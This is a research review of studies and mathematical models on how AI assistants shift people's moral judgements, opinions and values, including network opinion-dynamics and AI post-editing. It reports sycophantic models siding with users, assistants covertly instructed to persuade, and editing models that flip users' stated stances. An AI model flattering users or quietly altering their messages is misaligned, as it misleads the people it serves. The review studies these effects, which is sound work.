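**Moral judgements.** In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. Ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and those that started below 5 rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Neither shift had faded two weeks later among the 47 people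 who returned. Ratings didn't change after conversations with a neutral chatbot.

People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one next time anyway (regression to the mean), and the chatbot always pushed away from the extremes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Ratings in the neutral condition averaged 5.4, near the middle, so the same tendency would largely cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would have been a cleaner test. Also, although the title refers to moral values, the ratings are judgements of particular acts, and someone could become more lenient about the manager without caring less about fairness.

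### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all of these experiments, people wrote or talked about a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a custom assistant and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

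Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

The main obstacle was that the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the topic because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money, and they later added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw the assistant mention it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. The assistant's remarks were usually brief, and people whose habits gave it more openings were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect building up.

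Users also rated the persuasive assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is good evidence that a company would find it hard to shift opinions on a policy by quietly changing its assistant's instructions. It is weaker evidence about assistants whose slant comes from training and affects many subjects at once. Personal values may also come up more often than basic income does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. Such advice often touches on what people owe each other.

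### Agreeing with the user

An assistant can also affect people's views by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In an early test, reported in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five chatbots 333 opinionated statements on subjects such as abortion and climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, though the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.2.

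Cheng and colleagues gave 11 newer models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

They then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic AI or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined disputes, at about 2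 and 1.5 points.

Participants gave these ratings straight after the exchange, so the ratings don't show how long the effect lasts. Everyone in the comparison got a response from an AI, so some of the gap may exist because the critical model made people doubt themselves. The shift was in how people judged their own conduct in one dispute. Repeated shifts like this might change a person's values, for example by leading them to think they rarely owe anyone an apology, but nobody has shown that.

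People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, users began to back away from the persuasive assistant. Resistance may therefore protect people from an assistant that argues with them but do little against one that agrees with them.

In the personal assistant model, sycophancy only hides a mismatch, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes people more confident, which is more like an increase in stubbornness, k. Agreement may give people less reason to reconsider. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who got objective feedback on a draft added about 15 words on average, while those who got sycophantic feedback added 7 to 9. But people who got feedback from an ordinary AI also added only 9, and the final drafts didn't differ detectably in quality.

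### Has anyone measured values?

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closest. They used a standard psychological questionnaire that measures how important 19 values are to people. It separates values that serve a person's own interests, such as ambition, from those that concern relations with others. Someone choosing between a better job in another city and a partner who wants to stay has to weigh the two kinds against each other.

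The 200 American participants wrote advice for people with real dilemmas of this sort, and answered the questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, most talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read fixed considerations written by AI. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. Compared with the participants who read the fixed considerations, those who talked to a model shifted toward personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three models moved people in much the same direction.

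By the next dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations therefore probably changed which values people had in mind rather than the values themselves. That could still affect decisions people make while using the assistant. Rahman and colleagues also note that deliberate exercises can affect reported values for longer. One 30-minute exercise, which didn't involve a chatbot, had effects that were still detectable four weeks later.

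No study appears to have tracked people's values over months of ordinary use of an assistant. Velez and colleagues covered eight weeks, but they measured an opinion on one policy. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked for advice every day for five days, and the differences it reported were in how people sought advice and shared information. People's values normally change over years, so a study would need a long follow-up and a large comparison group to isolate the assistant's effect. Until someone runs one, nobody can rule out that the effect on values is close to zero.

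### Five users

How far a view moves matters for one user, but for a group it also matters whether everyone's views move toward the same position. If Ana thinks the town should care for elderly people and Carla thinks that their children should, a sycophantic assistant will agree with each of them. An assistant with a fixed opinion will give them both the same answer.

Suppose five users hold the views 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their mean is 0.5, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16)/5 = 0.08. The effect sizes below are made up for illustration.

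| What the assistant does | The five views afterwards | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.080 |
| Pulls everyone a fifth of the way toward 0.8 | 0.24, 0.40, 0.56, 0.72, 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.051 |
| Pushes everyone up by 0.06 | 0.16, 0.36, 0.56, 0.76, 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.080 |
| Agrees, and each view stays where it is | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.080 |
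| Agrees, and each view moves a fifth further from the middle | 0.02, 0.26, 0.50, 0.74, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.115 |

Persuasion toward one position narrows the range of views in a group because the people furthest from that position move the most. If everyone moves a fraction p of the way, the variance is multiplied by (1 − p)², which is 0.64 here. This narrowing would be progress if the scale measured belief in a conspiracy theory and people moved toward the view the evidence supports.

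A group can also move together without narrowing, as in the third row. Rahman and colleagues found something like this: their participants shifted in a common direction, but their values and advice didn't detectably converge. When a chatbot argues against each person's view, as in the experiments of Teng and of Velez, it tends to pull people toward the middle. Moving everyone a fifth of the way to 0.5 would reduce the variance to 0.051 and leave the mean unchanged.

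Agreement doesn't change the mean, and it preserves or widens the differences. Even the fourth row can do harm, because if agreement has made the five more confident, they will respond less to the next good reason to change. New evidence that would normally move everyone halfway to 0.5 would cut the variance to 0.02. If greater confidence halves that movement, the variance falls only to 0.045. The experiments support this row better than the last one, because Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt they were in a dispute, not whether their general views became more extreme.

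A real assistant may both have a slant and flatter its users, and the two effects can hide each other. If the slant pulls each user a fifth of the way toward 0.8 while flattery pushes them a fifth farther from 0.5, the combined effect moves every user up by 0.06, the same result as in the third row. So even if a study finds no narrowing, both effects may be present.

Fading also limits how much persuasion can narrow a group's views. If the pull toward 0.8 happened once a month and nothing faded, ten conversations would reduce the variance to about 0.001. But suppose people move 60% of the way back to their original views between conversations, roughly what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found after a month. Just before each conversation, the variance then settles at about 0.062 and the mean at about 0.54. The five users keep most of their differences however many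 conversations they have. If the conversations stopped, they would regain the rest, or nearly all of it if the small remaining effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found is typical.

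## How influence between users changes the outcome

So far each user has dealt only with an assistant. People in the town also talk to each other, so an assistant's effect on Carla can reach neighbours who never asked it anything.

People influence one another on matters close to values. TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* describes a survey of over 1,600 first-year students at two US universities, where roommate assignments were close to random. Students with a more conservative roommate became slightly more conservative over the year, and those with a more liberal one became slightly more liberal. But only 24% changed how they described their politics at all, so even a roommate's influence on views this settled seems weak.

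### Adding other people to the model

Tomašev and colleagues extend the personal-assistant model by adding a third pull on each user. At every step, two people who know each other both move toward the other by a fraction s of the gap between them. Suppose s = 0.05 and Ben, at 2, knows Ana, at 1, and Carla, at 10. Ana pulls him down by 0.05 and Carla pulls him up by 0.4. For person i, the full rule is

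Vᵢ changes at the rate s Σⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + a(Mᵢ − Vᵢ) + e(Eᵢ − Vᵢ)

where the sum runs over everyone i knows. The assistant's picture Mᵢ still follows Vᵢ at rate r, and the best-fitting view Eᵢ can now differ from person to person.

If V is a column holding everybody's values, and M and E hold the pictures and the best-fitting views, this becomes

V changes at the rate −sLV + a(M − V) + e(E − V)

The graph Laplacian, L, is a table of who knows whom. Each person's row has their number of connections on the diagonal and −1 for each person they know. Ben's row is (−1, 2, −1). Multiplying it by the three views gives −1 + 4 − 10 = −7, so the network moves his view by −0.05 × −7 = 0.35.

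By default, s and e are both 0.05. Tomašev and colleagues didn't fit either number to data about people, so the model's results may not describe any real town.

### Why the average ignores the network

On average, a connected town adapts as fast as Carla does alone, even though neighbours can learn from each other and hold each other back. Tomašev and colleagues prove that if everyone faces the same conditions and influence is mutual, the group's average follows the same path whatever the network looks like and however large s is.

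Influence between users doesn't change the group's average, because Carla's pull raises Ben's position by the same amount that his pull lowers hers. One step of social influence moves the trio from 1, 2 and 10 to 1.05, 2.35 and 9.60, and the mean stays at 4.33. Only the assistants and experience can move the average, so it follows the same two equations as a single user. With the default settings, the average of a thousand users trails drifting conditions by 40 steps, as Carla does on her own.

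The theorem assumes that any two users influence each other equally. In the DeGroot example, the trio settled at 4 instead of 4.33 because Ana gave Ben half her attention and he gave her only a third. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the simulations either. Each simulated user moves toward the mean of their neighbours, so a well-connected person affects a friend with few connections more than the friend affects them. Under steady drift the lag is the same, though, because people who are all equally far behind have no differences for influence to reduce.

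Influence between users can change how far each person lags without changing the average. Suppose conditions are drifting, Ben has no assistant, and Carla has a strong one (a = 0.5). If they never meet, Ben is 20 steps behind and Carla is 120. If they influence each other with s = 0.05, Ben is 53 steps behind and Carla is 87. The average is 70 either way, but Carla has passed part of her lag on to Ben, who doesn't use AI. Tomašev and colleagues give every user an assistant, which they admit is unrealistic. If only some people had one, the average lag would shrink in proportion, but avoiding assistants wouldn't fully protect people whose friends use them.

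After a sudden shock, the network affects how fast people converge with each other. The earlier equation for the speed of recovery still holds for each pattern of disagreement, with e replaced by e + sμ, where μ depends on how densely the network links the people who disagree. For two people who know only each other, μ is 2. At a = 0.1, the gap between them fades with a time constant of 20 steps, while their average still approaches the new conditions with a time constant of 46 steps. In the equation from Tomašev and colleagues, stronger ties only make gaps close faster, although they suggest that social forces may slow the return to equilibrium.

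They also prove that every shock eventually fades, for any mutual network and any positive settings. So a connected group, like a single user, is delayed but not permanently trapped, as long as people learn something from conditions. If they learn nothing from conditions (e = 0), the network changes the outcome a good deal. When Carla's talk with her mother moved her from 10 to 4, an assistant with a = r = 0.1 left her at 7. If she also has two friends who still hold 10, all three end up at 9 with assistants and at 8 without them.

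### Averaging out individual mistakes

Mutual influence can't move the average, so it can only help by bringing individuals closer to it. In the simulations of Tomašev and colleagues, without social influence, a lot of random wandering left users poorly fitted to conditions. As s rose, users' errors partly cancelled and the fit improved. In a population without assistants where everyone has many connections, setting s equal to e roughly halves the variance of individual errors.

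Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the diversity prediction theorem, which says that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their views. Suppose the view that fits the town best is 4. The squared errors of Ana, Ben and Carla are 9, 4 and 36, which average 16.33, and the variance of their views is 16.22. The difference, 0.11, is the squared error of their mean. If they talk until all three hold 4.33, each of them has a squared error of 0.11. But their views no longer differ, so if the best view later became 10, none of them would already hold it.

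Errors also cancel only if they differ from person to person. If everyone's assistant slants its advice the same way, the error from that slant remains however much people talk to each other.

When people estimate facts, the outcome seems to depend on who has the influence. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarises an online experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether concentrated influence helps depends on the first guesses. It tended to help when a few people guessed far too high, and first guesses in most of the 54 tasks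 roughly followed this pattern. If five people guess 3, 4, 4, 5 and 84 and the truth is 4, their average is 20. Giving extra weight to one person picked at random will usually bring the average closer to 4.

None of these tasks involved values. If there is no correct answer to the question of what children owe their parents, it isn't clear what people's errors would cancel out around.

### Groups with different needs

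The theorem about the average also assumes that everyone faces the same conditions. Suppose instead that the town has two neighbourhoods. In the first, most families still live close together and home care works well. In the second, most young people have left and a care home works better. Let the best-fitting view be +1 in the first neighbourhood and −1 in the second.

Once everything has settled, the assistants pull on nobody, as with a single user. Experience pulls the first neighbourhood up by e(1 − V₁). The second neighbourhood sits at −V₁ by symmetry, so it pulls the first one down by 2sV₁. Setting the two equal gives

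V₁ = e/(e + 2s)

| s as a multiple of e | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 (s = e = 0.05) | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

At the default settings, each neighbourhood has moved two thirds of the way from its best-fitting view to the middle. Tomašev and colleagues call this "normative mode collapse" and prove a general version. As s grows relative to e, the views of everyone in a connected network approach the average of all the best-fitting views. The mean squared misfit then approaches the variance of those best-fitting views, so it is larger in a society with more varied needs.

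The AI influence a doesn't appear in the formula. People cause the collapse by influencing each other, and it would happen just the same in a town with no AI. Personal assistants only slow the collapse here. If the neighbourhoods start at +1 and −1 and then come into contact, the gap shrinks to its final size with a time constant of 7 steps at a = 0, 20 at a = 0.1 and 49 at a = 0.5. If every assistant also pulled its user toward the developer's own values, the differences could shrink even between neighbourhoods that never met.

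The figure of 0.33 is also pessimistic, because it treats each neighbourhood as one person whose only contact is the other neighbourhood. In the version used for the simulations, people move toward the mean of their contacts, and the formula becomes e/(e + 2ps), where p is the share of a person's contacts who live in the other neighbourhood. With s = e, the first neighbourhood settles at 0.5 if half of everyone's contacts live in the other neighbourhood, and at 0.83 if only a tenth do.

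Some evidence from human groups suggests that the mix of contacts matters. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, put 456 students in China into groups of about 28. The students answered questions such as who bears the main responsibility for the Palestine-Israel conflict, on a scale from 1 to 99. In each of three rounds, they saw five other members' answers and revised their own. The researchers picked out seven students in each group whose answers were distinct from the rest. These minorities generally moved toward the majority further than the majority moved toward them. In some groups, the researchers arranged for three of the first five answers that each minority student saw to come from the rest of the minority, compared with about one expected by chance. Those minorities moved toward the majority more slowly,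 and they also drew the majority slightly toward them. The experiment took about 20 minutes and concerned opinions on current affairs, so we can infer little from it about how fast values would merge.

Normative mode collapse reduces diversity, but it can be reversed. The formula depends only on the current amount of contact, so if the neighbourhoods lost contact, their views would return to +1 and −1. Their views also still respond to events. If the first neighbourhood's best-fitting view rose by 1, its own view would rise by 0.67 and the other's by 0.33.

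### Well-connected people with outdated assistants

In real networks, a few people have far more influence than others. Tomašev and colleagues model this by giving some users, called hubs, much larger weights. In an ordinary random network, tying 10% of users to outdated assistants makes the population about 10% worse at tracking conditions. The decline is much greater when those users are hubs.

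Suppose Carla writes a newspaper column that the whole town reads, and her readers don't influence her. The best-fitting view drops from 10 to 4, but her assistant keeps treating her view as 10. At a = 0.1 she settles at 8, where the pull of her assistant balances the pull of experience. Her readers' assistants track their views perfectly, but with s = 0.05 the readers still settle at 6. If Carla were instead an ordinary resident in a town of a thousand, with the same assistant but with influence running both ways between her and others, she would shift the town's average by at most 0.012 points.

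But nothing in the model makes Carla's assistant stay outdated. Tomašev and colleagues assume that it does. As long as r is above zero, the assistant's picture of her catches up once conditions stop changing. Even at r = 0.01, a tenth of the default, Carla would approach 4 with a time constant of about 314 steps, and her readers would follow. Under steady drift, every assistant's picture lags its user by the same v/r, whether or not that user is a hub. Hubs therefore do special damage only if their assistants are worse than other people's.

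Real assistants have trouble keeping up with changes in their users. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on 15 months of generated activity across 16 apps for ten simulated users. As the history grew, the systems reconstructed users' current profiles less accurately. None managed both to keep the facts that were still true and to replace the ones that had changed, and the errors clustered on preferences, which users never stated outright. Searching the history for relevant passages may not help. When Li and colleagues gave models only the retrieved parts of a user's conversations, every model did worse than with the full history.

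A columnist probably leaves a longer record than most people, so her assistant might be further behind her current views. But public figures often announce when they change their minds, which makes it easier for an assistant to keep up. Nobody seems to have checked which effect is larger.

### Institutions that follow the public

Until now conditions have changed by themselves. But people partly make the conditions they live in, for example by voting for a council that builds a care home. Tomašev and colleagues therefore let the best-fitting view drift at an outside speed v while public opinion also pulls on it:

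E changes at the rate v + κ(V̄ − E)

V̄ is the public's average view, and κ is how closely institutions follow it. Eventually people and conditions move at a common speed w. The public then trails conditions by w(1 + a/r)/e, the same lag as Carla's, and this lag slows conditions down by κ times its size. So w = v − κw(1 + a/r)/e, which rearranges to

w = v / (1 + (κ/e)(1 + a/r))

The table uses κ = e = 0.05, r = 0.1 and v = 0.002.

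| AI influence a | Speed of change, as a share of the outside drift | Distance between people and conditions | The same distance if κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1/7 | 0.034 | 0.24 |

Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because the assistants slow down people, who in turn slow down institutions. Responsive institutions halve the speed even without AI, and strong assistants cut it to a seventh.

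The distances in the table count somewhat against the idea that this is harmful. The model measures well-being by how well values fit conditions, and the fit is better when institutions follow the public, because conditions then move more slowly and values stay closer to them. The loss appears only if you compare conditions with where the outside drift alone would have taken them. After 1,000 steps, the drift would have moved them by 2 units, but at a = 0.5 they have moved by about 0.29, and the shortfall keeps growing, whereas a single user's lag stops growing at 0.24. As with a single user, whether falling behind is bad depends on whether the drift is worth following.

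Responsive institutions also remove the guarantee that every shock fades, because that guarantee holds only if conditions don't respond to people. Suppose conditions jump from 10 to 4 while everyone still holds 10, and there is no further drift. Experience pulls people toward 4 and institutions pull conditions back toward 10 until the two meet. If both pulls are equally strong (κ = e), they meet at 7 without assistants, at 8 when a = 0.1, and at 9.1 when a = 0.5. They stay there permanently because people now fit their conditions. AI influence can therefore have a lasting effect on a whole group even when e isn't zero.

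I expect the real effect to be smaller, because the equation lets public opinion change all conditions. A council can cancel a care home because voters prefer home care, but it can't bring back the young people who moved away. The model also keeps the population fixed. In a real town, children grow up and old people die, and the newcomers have neither the old values nor an assistant that remembers them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their results apply only within a generation, which is a short time for institutions.

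### Groups that stop listening to each other

All of this assumes that people move toward each other however much they disagree. Tomašev and colleagues list this linear updating among the model's limitations, since real people sometimes respond to an opposing view by moving further away. They also try a milder alternative, bounded confidence, in which people influence each other only if their values are within a cut-off distance c. Separate clusters can then survive, each fitted to its own conditions. Distinct clusters also formed in a simulation with ten groups, where every ten steps each user reconnected to the ten people with the most similar values. When connections were random, the groups merged into a single cloud.

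With bounded confidence, the outcome can depend on where the groups start. Let c = 1.5 for the two neighbourhoods, with s = e = 0.05. If they start at +1 and −1, they are 2 apart, which is more than c, so they ignore each other and stay at those values. If they start close together, they settle at 0.33 and −0.33, close enough to keep influencing each other. Both outcomes are stable under the same conditions for any c between 0.67 and 2.

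A delay can then have permanent consequences. Suppose the neighbourhoods start apart, and a crisis makes 0 the best-fitting view for both for 20 steps. Without assistants, they come within 1.5 of each other after about 6 steps, begin to listen to each other, and continue after the crisis ends. At a = 0.1, this takes about 8 steps. At a = 0.5, it would take 28, so the crisis ends first and both neighbourhoods drift back to where they were. The strong assistants have kept them apart permanently, or at least until the next crisis. This protects each neighbourhood's fit with its own conditions but prevents them from listening to each other.

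Experiments give mixed support for this kind of splitting. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) watched 59 people revise their answers to factual questions after seeing someone else's answer and confidence. In their model, built from these observations, groups could converge or split. Wu and colleagues also ran some groups in which each student saw mostly opinions close to their own, as they might on a social media feed. This helped minorities hold on to their views in the later rounds but weakened their influence on the majority over time. Even so, the two sides tended to move toward each other in every version of the experiment.

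An assistant that brings in outside views may matter most within a like-minded cluster. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, had language models play the people in 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements. Adding an assistant instructed to stay neutral changed the final average rating on a five-point scale by 0.07 points in mixed groups and 0.12 in groups of similar people. Their explanation is that similar people push each other toward extremes, and a neutral voice holds them back. An assistant instructed to disagree had almost the same effect in both kinds of group, at 0.12 and 0.13. When it also had a profile of the user, its effect in mixed groups rose to 0.21.

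These shifts are small and occurred among simulated people. The measure ignores the direction of a change, so random variation alone would produce a number above zero. The groups of similar people also had four members instead of seven, which may have added to the variation. If the neutral assistant's effect is real, the personal assistants of Tomašev and colleagues couldn't reproduce it, because each one has information only about its own user's past and can't introduce anything from outside the cluster.

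## AI that edits or explains people's messages to each other

In the models so far, assistants talk to their users, and people talk to each other without AI. But some platforms also use AI to edit or explain what people write to each other. A resident posting on the town's forum might press one button to improve the post, and a reader might press another to have it explained. LinkedIn ran an improvement button for more than two years before dropping it in 2026, and X has a button that explains posts. If the AI behind such a button slightly favours one side, it can affect what people think their neighbours believe, even if nobody asks for its opinion.

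*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of lean in several models and worked out how it would affect a group.

### Which way the edits lean

Researchers gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve a Twitter post or turn a one-sentence argument into a post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

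Five classifiers per topic then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier turns the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and checks whether that list is closer to the average for texts labelled "in favour" or for those labelled "against". Together, the five classified about 87% of the human posts correctly. The lean is the edited post's score minus the original's. In one example, a mildly feminist post scored 0.70 and Llama's version scored 0.97.

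Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, made the Twitter posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. The other model families shifted posts in largely similar directions, though some shifts were too small to detect. These results exclude edits that flipped a post to the other side, because users would be unlikely to publish them, but such flips were common. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored in favour, and fewer than 1% went the other way. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model, the figures were 19% and 1%. In one post, a tag calling climate change a hoax was replaced with one calling for climate action.

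Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write its opinion on each topic. The models' stated opinions correlated with the leans in their edits at 0.41, so they account for only about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the stated opinions were favourable, but the edits shifted posts against it. A model's stated opinion is therefore a poor predictor of its edits.

Part of the lean may arise because polishing tends to make a post more upbeat, and an upbeat post about almost anything will probably score as in favour of it. This could explain why Gemma's edits favoured both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which is hard to explain as a political position. It would also fit the atheism result, since an upbeat version of a post mocking religion sounds friendly to religion. Whatever the cause, readers would still see a changed opinion.

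Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested whether about 10,000 readers would notice what the classifiers detect. They had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave them an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. On 100-point scales, readers who didn't know about the AI rated the AI-assisted writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. All three models tested had similar effects.

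These edits made people seem further from the middle, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues found a push toward one side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that heavy use of AI instead led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed, but they show that a model fitted to one kind of editing may not describe another.

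In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't reduce the extremity. Generating several drafts and picking the least distorting one cut it by 55%. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%, so companies may have little reason to use this method.

### How a small lean grows

The mathematical model starts from Friedkin and Johnsen's, in which people average what they hear with their original opinion. Here they hear the edited version. An edit turns an opinion x into

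y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that its edits leave unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives. Person i's next opinion is then

xᵢ(n+1) = k·xᵢ(0) + (1 − k) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [m·xⱼ(n) + (1 − m)·ν]

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. With k = 0.2 and m = 0.8, each person gives 20% of the weight to their original opinion, 64% to other people's opinions and 16% to the AI's neutral point.

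Suppose everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The network then drops out of the group's average, much as it did for the personal assistants. If the average starts at X₀ and settles at X, then

X = k·X₀ + (1 − k)[m·X + (1 − m)·ν]

Write B for the average shift from a single edit of everyone's original opinion, which is (1 − m)(ν − X₀), and D for the lasting shift, X − X₀. Subtracting X₀ from both sides gives D = (1 − k)(m·D + B), and solving for D gives

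D = B · (1 − k)/(k + (1 − k)(1 − m))

Suppose the town's average opinion is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI's neutral point is 0.8. With k = 0.2 and m = 0.8, a single edit moves the average by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The factor is 0.8/0.36 = 2.2, so the lasting shift is 0.06 × 2.2 = 0.13. The total shift is 0.048 after one round, 0.079 after two and 0.098 after three. It keeps growing because people take in each other's edited opinions, and the AI then edits the result again.

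The next table compares these edits with lighter ones that keep 95% of the writer's opinion. Each of these edits moves the average by 0.06, while each lighter edit moves it by 0.015.

| Stubbornness k | Lasting shift, m = 0.8 | Multiple of a single edit | Lasting shift, m = 0.95 | Multiple of a single edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 3.2 | 0.093 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 2.2 | 0.050 | 3.3 |
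| 0.3 | 0.095 | 1.6 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.014 | 1.0 |

The network amplifies the lean only if m(1 − k) is greater than k. At m = 0.8, the stubbornness k must be below 0.44. Gentler edits produce larger multiples but smaller shifts, so a large multiple doesn't by itself mean that opinion moved far.

The shift also needn't reduce diversity. If everyone in the town hears everyone else equally, each person ends up 0.13 higher than they would have without the AI, and the differences between them are unchanged.

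If the AI instead exaggerates every opinion by moving it 10% further from 0.5 (m = 1.1, ν = 0.5), a town that starts at 0.5 stays there, but one that starts at 0.6 ends up at 0.67. If real edits mostly make people sound more extreme, as Röttger and colleagues found, they might strengthen whichever side is already ahead.

The model also assumes that an edit changes a post's position but not how persuasive it is. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did, and 2.9 points further where the AI had distorted the most. People who use the AI may therefore gain influence over people who don't.

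### A simulation on Twitter's network

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the model on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users. In the main comparison, 60% of the users passed every post through Gemma and the rest never did. The simulated edits followed curves fitted to the measured edits instead of the straight line in the formula. On abortion, the average opinion always moved in favour, the direction Gemma leaned. It moved furthest when users weren't stubborn and the population was almost evenly split, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller side. The largest lasting shift was 8.9 times the single-edit shift.

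Under the formula above, a multiple of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, however gentle the edits. The comparison is rough because of the fitted curves, but the multiple probably comes from users who hardly hold on to their original opinions, or from a starting point where the single-edit shift is close to zero.

The network and the edits came from real data, but the users' opinions and stubbornness were invented. The simulation may understate the assistant's influence because its edits affect only readers, while the autocomplete experiments showed that writing with an opinionated assistant can also change the writer's own view. It may also overstate that influence, because Carla's friends know what she thinks about elderly care and might ignore a post that doesn't sound like her.

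### Explaining posts on X

An AI that explains a post can also favor one side through the background it includes. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" button, which uses the model Grok, with 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They used the instructions X has published for the feature. Grok explained each post five times, with three bullet points each time, which gave 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim by the side it supported.

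Of Grok's claims about the posts supporting abortion rights, 35% backed the post and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about the posts opposing abortion, more than half backed the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a post opposing abortion than one supporting abortion rights.

X's instructions to Grok contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The third is to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Removing it was the only change that made the lean statistically undetectable. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have foreseen its effect on that topic.

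This was a small test on one topic, with posts from 2016 and an AI as the judge. It measured Grok's claims, not their effect on readers. But it shows that a platform can give its AI a slant, or remove one, by changing a single line of instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law probably wouldn't stop this. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, but it's unclear whether a court would count a slanted edit or explanation as one.

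### If the AI is removed

Deleting that guideline would remove the lean from Grok's explanations. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, it would also undo the effect on people's opinions, because each person's original opinion never changes and keeps pulling them back. In the town with k = 0.2, the shift of 0.13 shrinks by a fifth in every round after the edits stop, so half of it is gone in about three rounds. The AI steers the group for as long as it runs, but it doesn't lock anything in, since everyone eventually ends up with the opinion they would have held without it.

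The shift outlasts the AI only if something else in the model changes. For example, the original opinions that anchor people might slowly move toward their current ones. If these anchors move 1% of the way each round, then after 100 rounds of editing the town's average opinion is 0.69, and the average anchor has risen from 0.5 to 0.60. If the edits then stop, the town's average settles at 0.61. The long-term persuasion results suggest that real anchors may move a little.

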